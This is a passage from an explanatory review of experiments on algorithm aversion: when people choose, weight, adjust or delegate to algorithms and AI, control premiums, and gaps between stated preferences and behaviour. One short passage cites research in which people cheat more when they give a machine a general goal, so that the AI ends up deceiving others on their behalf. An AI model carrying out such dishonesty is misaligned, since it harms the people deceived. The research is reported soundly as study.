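The same three researchers then looked for a way to get people to use a model they knew was imperfect. In the first study in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people forecast how 20 high school students had scored on a maths test. The researchers told everyone that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% used them. The share was 73% when people could overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students, and 76% when they could change every forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

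A second study, with 816 people online, varied how far they could move each forecast:

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

In the first study, the forecasts people made without seeing the model's differed from the model's by about 19 percentiles on average, so a change of 2 percentiles was very small. Someone who differed by 19 percentiles but could change the model's forecast by at most 2 had to give it a weight of at least 17/19, or about 0.9. Even so, allowing people to make that change raised the share who used the model by 21 percentage points, and they changed its forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. They also earned more than people who could change nothing, because more of them used the model.

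In a third study, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose it for later forecasts. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, a replication by another team, also found that aversion fell significantly when people could change the algorithm's results by a few percent. *Interaction Context is Key*, a meta-analysis by Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), found that such changes to how people interact with an algorithm have generally been the most effective kind of remedy in experiments.

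These experiments suggest that the demand for human control in polls could be both strong and easy to satisfy. Poll respondents who insist that humans stay in charge may have a real veto in mind, but the participants in these experiments behaved as if a token adjustment were most of what they wanted. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred using another person's forecasts when they could modify them, so the desire to adjust isn't specific to machines.

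The participants were risking only their own bonuses, though. Nobody has shown that people would be satisfied with being able to adjust an algorithm's forecast by only two percentiles when the decision is about parole.

### Rivals and tasks

The low figures in the 2015 study come from participants who had seen the model err. Those who had not seen it perform preferred it or were about evenly split, which is compatible with the 66% who chose the algorithm over themselves in Logg and colleagues' version of the air passenger task. The two lines of research are therefore less contradictory than they look. Later papers often cite the 2015 study as evidence that people reject algorithms in general, which Logg and colleagues point out is a misreading. They also cite a 1999 study in which people continued to prefer a computer's advice after seeing it make mistakes, so errors don't always put people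 off.

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is their own judgment or someone else's. In one of the 2015 studies, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. More of them bet on the model than in an otherwise identical study where the alternative was their own forecasts, although seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it. Some apparent algorithm aversion is therefore overconfidence, which would also make people less willing to rely on a human adviser. In a variation on the business school task, people who earned money for getting within 20 percentiles of the truth chose the model less often than people with stricter targets. They were more confident in themselves, but no less confident in the model.

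*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants, which found that trust in algorithms also depends on the task. People trust algorithms more with tasks they see as objective, meaning based on measurable facts, than with tasks they see as matters of opinion or intuition. When shown advertisements, people were as likely to click on an offer of financial advice from an algorithm as from a human, but significantly less likely to click on dating advice from an algorithm.

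This seems to conflict with the dating experiment by Logg and colleagues, in which people gave the algorithm more weight, but the tasks were different. Participants in that experiment guessed a stranger's ratings on a scale from 1 to 100, and the human advice came from 48 other people doing the same. That is a fairly objective task, even if the subject is romance. The people who saw the advertisements were deciding where to get advice about their own love lives.

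Describing a task differently can also change how objective it seems. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, by Castelo and colleagues, reports an experiment with two Facebook advertisements for algorithmic dating advice. More people clicked on the one that claimed that quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date. In another experiment, people relied less on an algorithm to predict a stock index if they had read that feelings and intuition drive share prices, but not if they had also read about algorithms that compose music and recognise emotions.

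The polls have a similar pattern. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted AI to do the least in mental health and emotional support, which most people would call subjective. Castelo and colleagues also found that evidence of an algorithm's superior performance is less convincing when a task seems subjective. If people see sentencing or hiring as a matter of judgement, a good track record may persuade them more slowly than it would for medical scans.

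### Choosing an adviser and using its advice

Dietvorst and colleagues mostly asked people to choose a forecaster, while Logg and colleagues mostly measured how far people moved toward advice. The same person can look quite different on the two measures. Suppose someone thinks the best forecast would give 55% of the weight to her own estimate and 45% to the algorithm's. If she has to pick one, she picks her own every time, and the algorithm seems to have no influence on her. If she can revise her estimate after seeing the algorithm's, she moves 45% of the way toward it.

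In the maths test study, only 32% of people chose the model when they had to accept all its forecasts or none. Another group saw each of the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked. Their final answers were about 8 percentiles from the model's, compared with 19 for people who forecast without seeing them, so they gave the model a weight of very roughly 0.56. That may be an overestimate because they saw the model's forecast before forming an opinion, but they don't seem to have rejected its advice.

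Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, used the distinction to explain conflicting findings about feedback. In earlier studies, people who predicted from several facts about a case, such as an applicant's test scores and work experience, preferred algorithms until they learned how the forecasts turned out, and then preferred human judgement. People who forecast the next values of a time series, such as monthly sales, preferred human judgement at first and algorithms after feedback.

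Harvey and De Baets noticed that the two groups of studies also used different measures. The first had asked people to choose between forecasts, while the second had measured how much they used advice. When Harvey and De Baets asked people to choose between forecasts of a time series, feedback turned them away from the algorithm, as in the first group. The difference between the two groups' results seems to have come from the measure rather than the type of forecast.

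The same feedback could make people choose an algorithm less often but use its advice more. A person who learns that her own forecasts and the algorithm's are both often wrong has a good reason to combine them, and less reason to stake her whole bonus on the algorithm's alone.

In a second experiment, Harvey and De Baets found that guidance on how accurate the two kinds of forecast were could eliminate the effect of feedback. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, told people how accurate the algorithm was and gave them training and feedback to assess their own accuracy. Participants then tended to rely on the algorithm selectively, rather than always or never.

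Polls that force a choice between a human and an algorithm resemble the experiments on choosing a forecaster, while reading a chatbot's answer and then making up your own mind is more like taking part in an advice-taking study. So even people who would pick the human if they could have only one can be expected to use AI advice heavily. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, measured both preference and use of advice in the same people, and found that the kind of adviser people preferred was no guide to whether they followed the advice or how far. The maths test study also suggests that when people have to accept an algorithm's decisions unchanged, they will be less willing to take part than their willingness to use its advice would imply.

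### Language models

Language models differ from these older algorithms in ways that could affect how people respond to their advice. They explain themselves in ordinary language and answer subjective questions as readily as objective ones, and most of their users have used them before. There is still little evidence on how much weight people give their advice compared with identical advice from a human.

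In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants read that five answers to economic questions came from either human economists or AI chatbots, then judged whether each answer was correct. Some of the questions were objective and others subjective. Participants did not systematically favour the answers they thought came from humans, even though the humans were presented as experts. In most of Logg and colleagues' experiments, the human alternative was another participant.

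Antoniou designed the experiment to separate two possible reasons for aversion to algorithms. People might believe that algorithms are less able, or they might dislike choosing an algorithm whatever its ability. In Antoniou's model, a person approves an answer if the quality she expects is at least as great as her distaste for its source. Her expectation combines her prior belief about the source with what she can tell from the answer itself.

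Suppose a rater expects economists' answers to deserve 6 out of 10 and chatbots' answers to deserve 4, and she reads an answer that looks like a 5. If she gives equal weight to her prior belief and to the answer, she will rate it 5.5 if it comes from an economist and 4.5 if it comes from a chatbot. On a factual question that she can check, she might put 90% of the weight on the answer, and the ratings would be 5.1 and 4.9. If she instead had a simple dislike of chatbots that took one point off their scores, it would do so in both cases. So if aversion disappears when quality is easy to judge, it probably came from beliefs, which a good track record could change. In this experiment, however, there was no aversion to chatbots.

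Other recent results are mixed. Antoniou cites two studies from 2024. In Buchanan and Hickman's, people who knew whether a human or an AI had written a text were equally sceptical of both. Schaap and colleagues found little aversion to algorithms in either finance or dating. But Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, also in 2024, found that people still underused algorithms after learning how well they performed, although the information helped.

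Antoniou's participants judged whether answers were correct, which is different from letting an answer change one's own decision. They also did not go through a series of chatbot answers and learn how many were wrong, as participants in the 2015 experiments did with the model's forecasts. Chatbot users rarely get such systematic feedback either, and many act on answers without checking them. Dietvorst and colleagues predicted that people would be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see. If they are right, some of the current reliance on chatbots could fall quickly after obvious failures, even if the chatbots are more accurate than the people they advise.

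## Experiments on handing over the decision itself

People may dislike letting an algorithm make a decision for them even when they expect it to do better than they would. Experiments on advice cannot detect this reluctance, and neither can experiments in which people bet on either a model's forecasts or their own, because those who bet on themselves may simply think they forecast better. To isolate the wish to decide, researchers have to find out what people believe about their chances, or vary how much they pay people to delegate. In experiments that do this, people give up some money to keep decisions, but they seem no more reluctant to delegate to an AI than to another person.

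### The price of keeping a decision

Suppose a woman has a 60% chance of winning $10 if she makes a decision herself, and an algorithm has a 70% chance of winning it for her. Her expected winnings are $6 if she decides and $7 if she delegates. If she knows this and still refuses to delegate, she gives up $1 in expectation, so her control premium is at least $1. But if she refuses because she overconfidently puts her own chance at 75%, her control premium may be zero. Evidence of the algorithm's accuracy could correct her overconfidence, but it could not correct a preference for control.

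In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) separated the desire for control from confidence in one's own ability, using an experiment that involved no AI. Participants estimated their chances of answering some quiz questions correctly and a partner's chances of answering others. They then chose whether to bet on themselves or on the partner. If they had cared only about money, their estimates would have led them to bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices. They did so in 64.9%, and on average they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

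The working-paper version, *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012), reports this premium in dollars. Each bet paid $20 if it succeeded, and average expected earnings were about $8. The average premium was between $0.62 and $1.19, depending on how it was calculated. Even at the higher figure, a typical participant who expected to earn $8 by relying on herself would have relied on her partner if she expected to earn more than about $9.20 that way.

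Participants varied a lot around this average. In the working paper, 69 participants made choices that fitted a consistent trade-off between money and control. By the more cautious method, 45 of them had no control premium, 18 paid to keep control, and 6 paid to avoid it.

Participants may also have given up more for control when they could not see how much they were giving up. Most of them had their own probability estimates on the screen when they chose. Another group, who never made estimates, bet on themselves five percentage points more often. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If it is real, it is a reason to expect polls to overstate the demand for control, since polls rarely show respondents what they would have to give up.

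### Paying people to let go

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024), in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, used a menu of payments to measure how willing people are to cede control to an algorithm. On each line of the menu, participants chose between relying on their own assessment and relying on the algorithm's, and the reward for ceding control changed from line to line. The reward at which a person switched to the algorithm measured how averse they were to it.

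Suppose a participant always earns $10 for a correct answer of her own, while a correct answer from the algorithm earns her $6 on the first line of the menu, $7 on the second, and so on up to $12. She is right 60% of the time and the algorithm 75%. Her own answer is therefore worth $6 in expectation, and the algorithm's is worth 75% of what that line pays, so the algorithm is the better bet once it pays more than $8. If she switches to the algorithm at $9, she shows no aversion to it. If she holds out until $11, she has turned down an expected $7.50 (0.75 × $10) to keep $6. If she switches at $7, she accepts an expected $5.25 instead of $6, so she is paying to use the algorithm.

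A menu like this measures how strong a person's aversion is, while a single yes-or-no choice would show only whether she refused. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf ran the experiment with and without information about the algorithm's performance to see how much of the aversion came from underestimating it. The information made people more willing to rely on the algorithm, even when ceding control cost them more than trusting themselves, but they still underused it.

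The same two economists, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, then tested in *Delegating in the Age of AI* (2025) whether the remaining reluctance was about algorithms at all. In two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, participants could delegate decisions to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. They delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents outperformed them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

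If that result holds up, much of what psychologists call algorithm aversion is a preference for deciding things oneself. That preference would also explain why people like being able to adjust an algorithm's output, even slightly. But it cannot explain most of the opposition to AI in parole or lending, because poll respondents don't make those decisions now and would gain no control if a human official made them. Respondents must want something else there, such as a fairer decision or someone who has to answer for it. So a small control premium in the laboratory does not imply that their opposition is weak.

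### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave people the same AI model in three roles to see which they would use. The 243 participants played a bargaining game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips and had a private value for each colour. Players took turns proposing trades, such as 7 red chips for 3 green ones, which the other two could accept or decline. They received a $10 fee plus an average bonus of $4.50, based on their gains from trade.

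Everyone played three games in random order, with a different kind of help in each:

- An Advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- A Coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

Players could also act without the AI on any turn. On the four-step ladder, the Advisor acted only after approval, and the Delegate decided without review, but only for that turn.

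Afterwards, 44% of participants said they would want the Advisor if they played again, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none of them. During the games, though, they used the AI almost as often with the Delegate (49% of their offers) as with the Advisor (55%). The two measures are not directly comparable, because a player could name only one favourite but could use the AI in every game. Still, someone who saw only the survey answers would probably have expected players to use the Delegate much less than they did.

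Players with the Advisor had the final say, but about 71% of those who asked it for an offer submitted that offer unchanged. This suggests very roughly 39% of all offers in Advisor games were exactly what the AI had recommended, while the Delegate made 49% of the offers in its games.

Players were less willing to hand over the choice to accept or decline someone else's offer. In all three games, they used the AI for only 26% to 29% of these choices, and they used it less as the game went on. Zhu and colleagues suggest that players found these choices simpler and soon learned to trust their own judgement.

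The groups did best with the Delegate, though the evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Zhu and colleagues measured each group's gains as a percentage of the most it could have gained. Groups in an earlier study without AI averaged 54%. Groups with access to the Delegate averaged about 8 percentage points more, compared with 3 for the Coach and less than 1 for the Advisor. None of these differences is statistically significant after correcting for testing three roles at once (for the Delegate, p = 0.10).

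It is also unclear whether individuals lost money by refusing to delegate. In Delegate games, players who never used the AI for an offer gained slightly more on average than players who did. They may have been better bargainers, or they may have benefited from good offers made by other players' Delegates. In the second case, each player would have had some reason to let the others delegate.

People who preferred the Advisor often said it was effective, and many also mentioned control. One wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." People who preferred the Delegate valued having less to think about. Some of those who wanted no AI distrusted it or thought they could decide better alone.

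Zhu and colleagues interpret the preference for the Advisor mainly as algorithm aversion, but they deliberately did not tell players that the AI had outperformed humans at this game. A player who doesn't know how well an AI plays has good reason to check its offers, even if she cares only about her bonus. The experiment therefore shows that people like to keep a veto over an AI of unknown quality, but not how many would give up money to keep one over an AI they knew to be better.

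### Choosing which agent to trust

People who are willing to delegate may still pick the wrong agent. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 US adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then to write instructions telling an AI how to choose for them. One AI agent saw only the person's choices, and another saw only the instructions. Participants had to pick one of the two agents to choose for them in 13 new pairs, and that agent's choices could determine their bonus. They also made their own choices in the new pairs, so Ellis and Huang could check how well each agent matched those choices.

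Most participants (82%) picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But among those for whom one agent really was better, only 56% picked it, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. On average, the agent that saw past choices matched 74% of a person's new choices, and the agent that saw instructions matched 71%. An AI that knew nothing about the person matched 65%.

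Participants could not keep the decision for themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure willingness to delegate. It does help in interpreting delegation when it happens. Participants made real choices with money at stake, and most of those choices were consistent with their beliefs, but the beliefs were often wrong. If millions of people choose one kind of AI agent over another, they reveal which kind they expect to serve them better, but they may be mistaken.

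Agents given the written instructions also did worse than agents given the choices, even though participants had a financial incentive to write the instructions well. Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to how hard people find it to put their preferences into words. When an AI wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, an agent using them did about as well as one that saw the choices directly. Two well-chosen past choices were enough to match the human-written instructions. People who give an agent a short written brief may therefore be delegating more than they realise, because the agent has to fill in whatever they couldn't articulate.

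However, people do not necessarily want an agent that imitates them. *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, from the Swiss economics institute TWI, describes another lottery experiment, in which most people were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised their expected winnings. Clearly fewer delegated to an algorithm that tried to choose as they would, based on their previous choices. After a bet that paid nothing, people were more inclined to abandon the imitator, but not the maximiser. People may prefer the maximiser because it offers an improvement they can easily understand, while the imitator does little that they could not do themselves.

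### Control or better results

In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) had people weigh control against results. In three experiments, each with about 210 people, participants compared an algorithm with a human expert. Each could offer good or poor results, and could either leave the final decision to the participant or act without asking. The researchers varied results and control independently for the algorithm and the expert, so a participant might compare a profitable algorithm that she could not overrule with a less profitable expert whom she could.

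Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The table shows how far the average rating moved towards the algorithm when it gave better results, and when people had the final say.

| Decision | Stakes | Better results | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing 10% of monthly income | Imagined | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Investing £1 | Real | 2.0 points | No significant effect |
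| Choosing a date | Imagined | 1.3 points | 1.7 points |

For investments, better results meant a predicted return of 21% instead of 3%. With real money, people chose whichever adviser promised the higher return, and neither having control nor having a human adviser made a significant difference. In a 2023 experiment on delegated investing by Germann and Merkle, participants also cared mainly about returns and had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm as the intermediary.

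How much people care about control seems to depend more on the type of decision than on whether it is real, since control mattered little for investments even when the money was imaginary. Schaap put more weight on whether the situation is concrete. Discussing an earlier study in Radboud University's *People are open to algorithms if they benefit from them*, Schaap said that objections to algorithms fall away in concrete situations. Nobody in these experiments handed over a real choice of date, and the real investment was tiny. The better return was worth 18 pence more than the worse one, and the final say was a button to buy or abort a trade that would be over within minutes.

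The dating experiment also separates the preference for a human decision-maker from the preference for personal control, which polls tend to combine. Participants slightly preferred the human expert when both options gave them the same amount of control. When they had the final say only with the algorithm, their average preference was 5.55 out of 7, where higher numbers favor the algorithm. When they had it only with the human, the average was 2.22. Most of them would apparently choose a machine they could overrule over a person they could not. A poll that asked only whether a human or an algorithm should choose would have found a mild preference for humans and missed the much stronger preference for having a say.

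### Handing over the blame

Earlier experiments found that people sometimes delegate decisions to other people because they would rather not be responsible. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) tested whether they also do this with AI, in two studies with more than 5,600 participants. By default, $5 would go to a charity to protect one child from malaria with a mosquito net. Participants could instead direct $7 to a charity to give vitamin A to seven children. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten.

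Participants could make the decision themselves or delegate it, in which case they would never learn the outcome. A random half could delegate to another participant, and the rest to an AI they knew almost nothing about. In the first study, mostly of students, 17% of those offered the AI delegated, compared with 7% of those offered a human. In the second, which used broadly representative German and US samples, 28% delegated to the AI and 18% to the human. Large majorities kept the decision, but participants delegated more often to the AI than to a human, even though surveys and hypothetical dilemmas usually find that people want humans to make moral decisions.

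In the second study, some participants faced only an imagined version of the decision:

| Delegate | Imagined decision | Real decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 25.9% delegated | 29.7% delegated |
| Another participant | 20.7% delegated | 15.9% delegated |

The hypothetical question understated delegation to AI by about 4 percentage points and overstated delegation to a human by about 5. So hypothetical bias can either understate or exaggerate how much people will delegate.

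Hüholt and Szech suggest that people find real decisions burdensome, and that AI gives them a respectable way to avoid making them. Handing a hard moral choice to a random stranger looks like evasion, but people who hand it to an AI can tell themselves that it will choose better. Consistent with this, when people could delegate to an AI, they rated AI's ability to make such decisions more highly if the decision was real. When they could delegate only to a human, their ratings of AI did not depend on whether the decision was real. People who delegated also felt less responsible, especially if they delegated to an AI, though people who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to delegate.

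The evidence for this motive is only suggestive. The change in ratings was small (d = 0.17). In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said that it would make a better decision, and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a human, 4% said that the human would make a better decision, and 44% mentioned handing over responsibility. These answers may simply mean that people had more faith in the AI than in a stranger. Hüholt and Szech suspect that this faith is partly an excuse, and the ratings provide some support for that, but it is hard to tell whether people held the belief honestly or because it was convenient.

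People might also use a machine to do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using tasks in which participants could earn more by cheating. Participants cheated more when they could give a machine a general goal than when they had to spell out what it should do. Someone who tells a machine to maximise profit doesn't have to tell it to lie. Hüholt and Szech cite evidence that people don't correct a machine's decision when it benefits them, and that observers punish someone less for a bad outcome if he delegated the decision to a machine rather than to a person.

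This motive could put decision-makers in conflict with the people their decisions affect. In the second study, 41% of participants who found the donation decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. If managers and officials behave similarly, they will be most tempted to hand over painful decisions, such as layoffs, which poll respondents most insist a human should make. An official who wants to avoid blame may also oversee the AI poorly, because correcting it would make him responsible for the decision again.

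### Small sums and short handovers

Most of the conditions that increase delegation in these experiments are ones that AI companies can provide or that better AI will bring, including evidence that the AI is accurate, a higher expected payoff, and a way to keep the final say where people care about having it. People also delegate more when decisions are hard, whatever companies do. If the typical control premium is around a tenth of expected earnings and an AI does 30% better than its user, she should be willing to delegate in most cases where she can measure the result and believes the measurement. Delegation could therefore grow a great deal even if people want control as much as they do now.

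It is unclear how far these results apply outside the laboratory, because participants were deciding only about a few dollars or small donations to one of two good charities. The experiments could overstate or understate the premium people would pay for control when the stakes are higher. Someone who gives up 10% of an $8 bet to stay in control might refuse to give up 10% of her salary, but she might also pay far more to control her medical treatment than to control a bet.

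The handovers were also brief. In the bargaining game, a player who regretted using the Delegate could make the next offer herself, and the other experiments ended within an hour or two. No participant forgot how to do the task or lost the option of having a human do it. None of these experiments measured how much people value being able to take decisions back later.

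## Direct tests of whether stated preferences match behaviour

Polls and experiments usually involve different people, so a gap between their results may only reflect who took part. A more direct test compares what people say with what they do, using either the same people or randomly assigned groups. In most of these tests, a stated preference for human or AI advice predicts little about how people use the advice. People aren't consistently more accepting of AI in practice than in what they say, and in two of three recent reviews they were less favourable to AI when they had to act than when they only gave an opinion.

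### Preferring an adviser and using its advice

Himmelstein and Budescu asked people to forecast geopolitical events, with advice from different sources. The forecasters said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second of two studies, they preferred a hybrid of human and algorithmic sources to either alone, whatever the subject. None of these preferences affected how much they changed their forecasts in response to the advice.

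The forecasters responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own belief and how confident the adviser was compared with them. Suppose a woman who prefers human advice about politics puts the chance of an early election at 30%, then reads advice putting it at 55%. How much she changes her estimate would depend on the 25-point gap and how sure the adviser seems, and would be about the same whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm.

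Research on advice in general has found something similar. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that signs of the advice's quality were the only factor that independently predicted how much weight people gave it.

But people in these experiments often received advice they had not asked for. Outside the laboratory, someone who prefers human advisers may never open a chatbot. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), a follow-up in the journal *Decision*, addressed this by having forecasters request advice from the adviser they preferred. They tended to choose the human–algorithm hybrid when it was available. However, the kind of adviser made no difference to how they revised their forecasts, and having the hybrid available did not make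 them more accurate.

So preferences can affect whom people consult even if they don't affect how much the advice influences them. AI advice could still influence someone who would never seek it out if it appears unrequested, for example in a summary above search results. The follow-up also found that when people had to pay for advice, they asked for it more selectively, and the advice they got improved their accuracy more. Many people pay nothing extra for each question they ask a chatbot, so they have little reason to be selective.

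Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, studied a preference about how AI systems are built. Their 216 participants in the UK judged whether each of 20 patients had heart disease and whether the home team had won each of 20 football matches, earning 20 pence per correct answer. Participants answered each case using 12 facts about it. If a model that used only six of those facts disagreed, they saw its answer and could switch to it.

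About half of the participants could choose who picked the six facts. They chose an expert and an algorithm together 48% of the time, an expert alone 32%, and an algorithm alone 20%. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of the three methods. In reality, the model used the same six facts and gave the same advice under every method.

When the model disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 45% of the time. It made no significant difference whether an expert or an algorithm had chosen the facts the model was built on, or whether participants could choose between the two methods. But the results don't rule out an effect of the selection method. Very roughly, they are compatible with people following the model built on the algorithm's choices anywhere from 11 percentage points less often to 3 points more often than the one built on the expert's.

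Preferences also didn't match behaviour when the two tasks were compared. Somewhat more participants wanted an expert alone to pick the facts for heart disease (37%) than for football (28%), but participants switched to the model's answer more often for heart disease (54% compared with 38%). Switching would have helped them more in football, where the model was right in 69% of the disagreements, compared with 53% for heart disease.

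Kornowicz and Thommes describe this as a difference between stated preferences and actual use. But participants who chose a method had reason to think their choice would affect the advice they got, and therefore their pay, so the mismatch is at least partly between choosing a source and using its advice. The same may be true of an experiment they cite by Rabinovitch and colleagues, in which people explicitly preferred a human adviser to an algorithm but used the advice of both equally.

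### Rating a story and paying for it

A forecaster who wants a bonus has a reason to accept help from any source, but readers of fiction might care about the source for its own sake. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 US adults the first part of a short story written by OpenAI's GPT-4 and meant to represent the work of the author Jason Brown. They told half of the readers that GPT-4 had written it and let the other half believe that Brown had.

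The researchers then interrupted the story and asked readers for the most they would give up to read the ending, both in cents from a 50-cent bonus and in minutes spent transcribing text. To encourage honest answers, they drew the actual price at random. Suppose the ending is worth 20 cents to a reader and she says so. If the price is 15 cents, she pays 15 and reads on. If it is 30, she keeps her money and stops. If she had said 40, she might have paid 30 cents for something worth 20 to her, and if she had said 10, she might have missed the ending at a price of 15.

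In Abel and Johnson's experiment, readers who thought AI had written the story rated its quality 0.28 standard deviations lower than readers who thought a person had. But both groups offered almost the same amount to read the ending, about 18 cents or a little over two minutes of work. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes other experiments, with thousands of readers, that repeatedly found lower ratings when readers thought AI had written the text. Changing the style or the characters did not consistently reduce this difference.

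Afterwards, 37% of readers said that they would pay more for a story by a human than for one by AI. Among these readers, those who believed that Brown had written the story rated it half a standard deviation higher than those who believed that AI had, but did not offer significantly more money or time. Only about 240 readers had stated this preference, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

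All the readers were already halfway through the story when they named a price, and some might have refused to start a story by AI. They also answered in private, and Abel and Johnson suggest that people might pay extra for human writing when others can see them do it. Readers give up no authority by reading a story, so the experiment is better evidence about the gap between ratings and purchases than about delegation.

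### Hypothetical bias

The readers who said they would pay more for human writing, but did not, showed hypothetical bias. Logg and Schlund proposed in a 2024 working paper that the difference between hypothetical questions and real judgements could explain why some studies find algorithm aversion and others find algorithm appreciation. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) summarise the evidence in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, writing that people use algorithmic advice more consistently when making actual judgements than when responding to hypothetical scenarios.

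Sunstein and Gaffe give the example of an official deciding whether to use an algorithm to screen travellers for security risks. In a survey, people might prefer to rely on human judgement, but Sunstein and Gaffe ask whether an official would really decline to use an accurate algorithm. They think that measuring aversion to algorithms properly probably requires more field studies, and they leave open whether imagined and real choices differ in general or only in certain situations.

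The causes of aversion that they list suggest that real stakes would weaken some kinds of aversion but not others. Ignorance of why algorithms perform well should matter less when mistakes have serious consequences, because people then have a reason to find out. There is no obvious reason for a moral objection to being judged by a machine to weaken when the judgement is real, and the desire for agency could well be stronger for a real decision. The official in the example is also not the person being screened, so even if officials adopted the algorithm readily, their behaviour would not show what travellers would accept.

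Hypothetical questions also tend to ask whom people would choose, while judgement tasks measure how much advice changes their judgements, so the results could differ even without hypothetical bias. To isolate the bias, researchers must change only whether the decision is real. Hüholt and Szech did this in their donation experiment, and people delegated somewhat more to AI and somewhat less to another person when the decision was real. These differences fit Logg and Schlund's proposal, but they are small compared with the majorities in polls.

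People also avoid algorithms when real money is at stake. The participants who abandoned a better forecasting model in the 2015 experiments were risking their own bonuses. In a 2019 field study by Luo and colleagues (cited in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, 2026), a chatbot sold as well as professional human agents, but purchases fell when customers learned that it was a machine. Because the study measured purchases, the drop can't be explained merely by customers giving the answer that sounded responsible.

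### Three ways of separating attitudes from behaviour

Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, allow a broader test. They use Cohen's d, which is positive when people favour AI and negative when they favour humans. However, each separates attitudes from behaviour differently.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025) covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants and classifies every outcome as either an attitude or a behaviour. Its main finding is that people favour AI (d = 0.27) when they see it as more capable than humans and see no need for personalised treatment. Otherwise, they favour humans (d = −0.50).

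The preference for AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. If people liked AI more than they admitted, it should have been stronger in behaviour. According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the articles in the analysis date from 2000 to 2022, so they provide almost no evidence about how people respond to ChatGPT and its successors.

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that compares bystanders, who evaluate advice without acting on it, with decision-makers, who have to accept or reject it. Bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI content. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, but less so when the decision felt psychologically distant, for example because it had little personal relevance.

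People rated health plans from AI as highly as plans from humans when they did not have to follow them, but were more likely to adopt the human plans. People count as decision-makers here if they consider following the advice themselves, even if nothing real depends on their answer, so someone who only imagines being a patient could count as one.

The third and most detailed review, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), analysed 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found a modest average preference for humans (d = −0.21). With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 44% of the time. The results also varied widely. A new result would be expected to fall anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

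Zehnle and colleagues sorted people's responses into feelings, thoughts and behaviour, and put 131 effects in the behaviour group. They also recorded whether a study measured actual behaviour, which was true for only 67 effects. At least 64 of the "behavioural" effects must therefore be based on something else, presumably stated intentions, such as how likely a person would be to use a product.

They conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic. The full results, in a file called *Descriptive Statistics*, give only weak support for this when one looks at each feature of a study separately:

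| Feature of the study | Average d with it | Average d without it | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured actual behaviour | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| Rewarded participants according to their choices | −0.16 | −0.22 | 0.54 |
| Took place in the field | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0.80 |
| Had participants respond to both AI and a human | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.04 |
| Compared AI with a human expert | −0.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
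| Gave the AI extensive autonomy | −0.28 | −0.05 | < 0.001 |

Aversion was lower in studies that measured behaviour or offered incentives, but both differences could easily be due to chance. It was slightly higher in field studies, which contributed only 21 effects. Aversion varied much more clearly with who the human was and how much autonomy the AI had.

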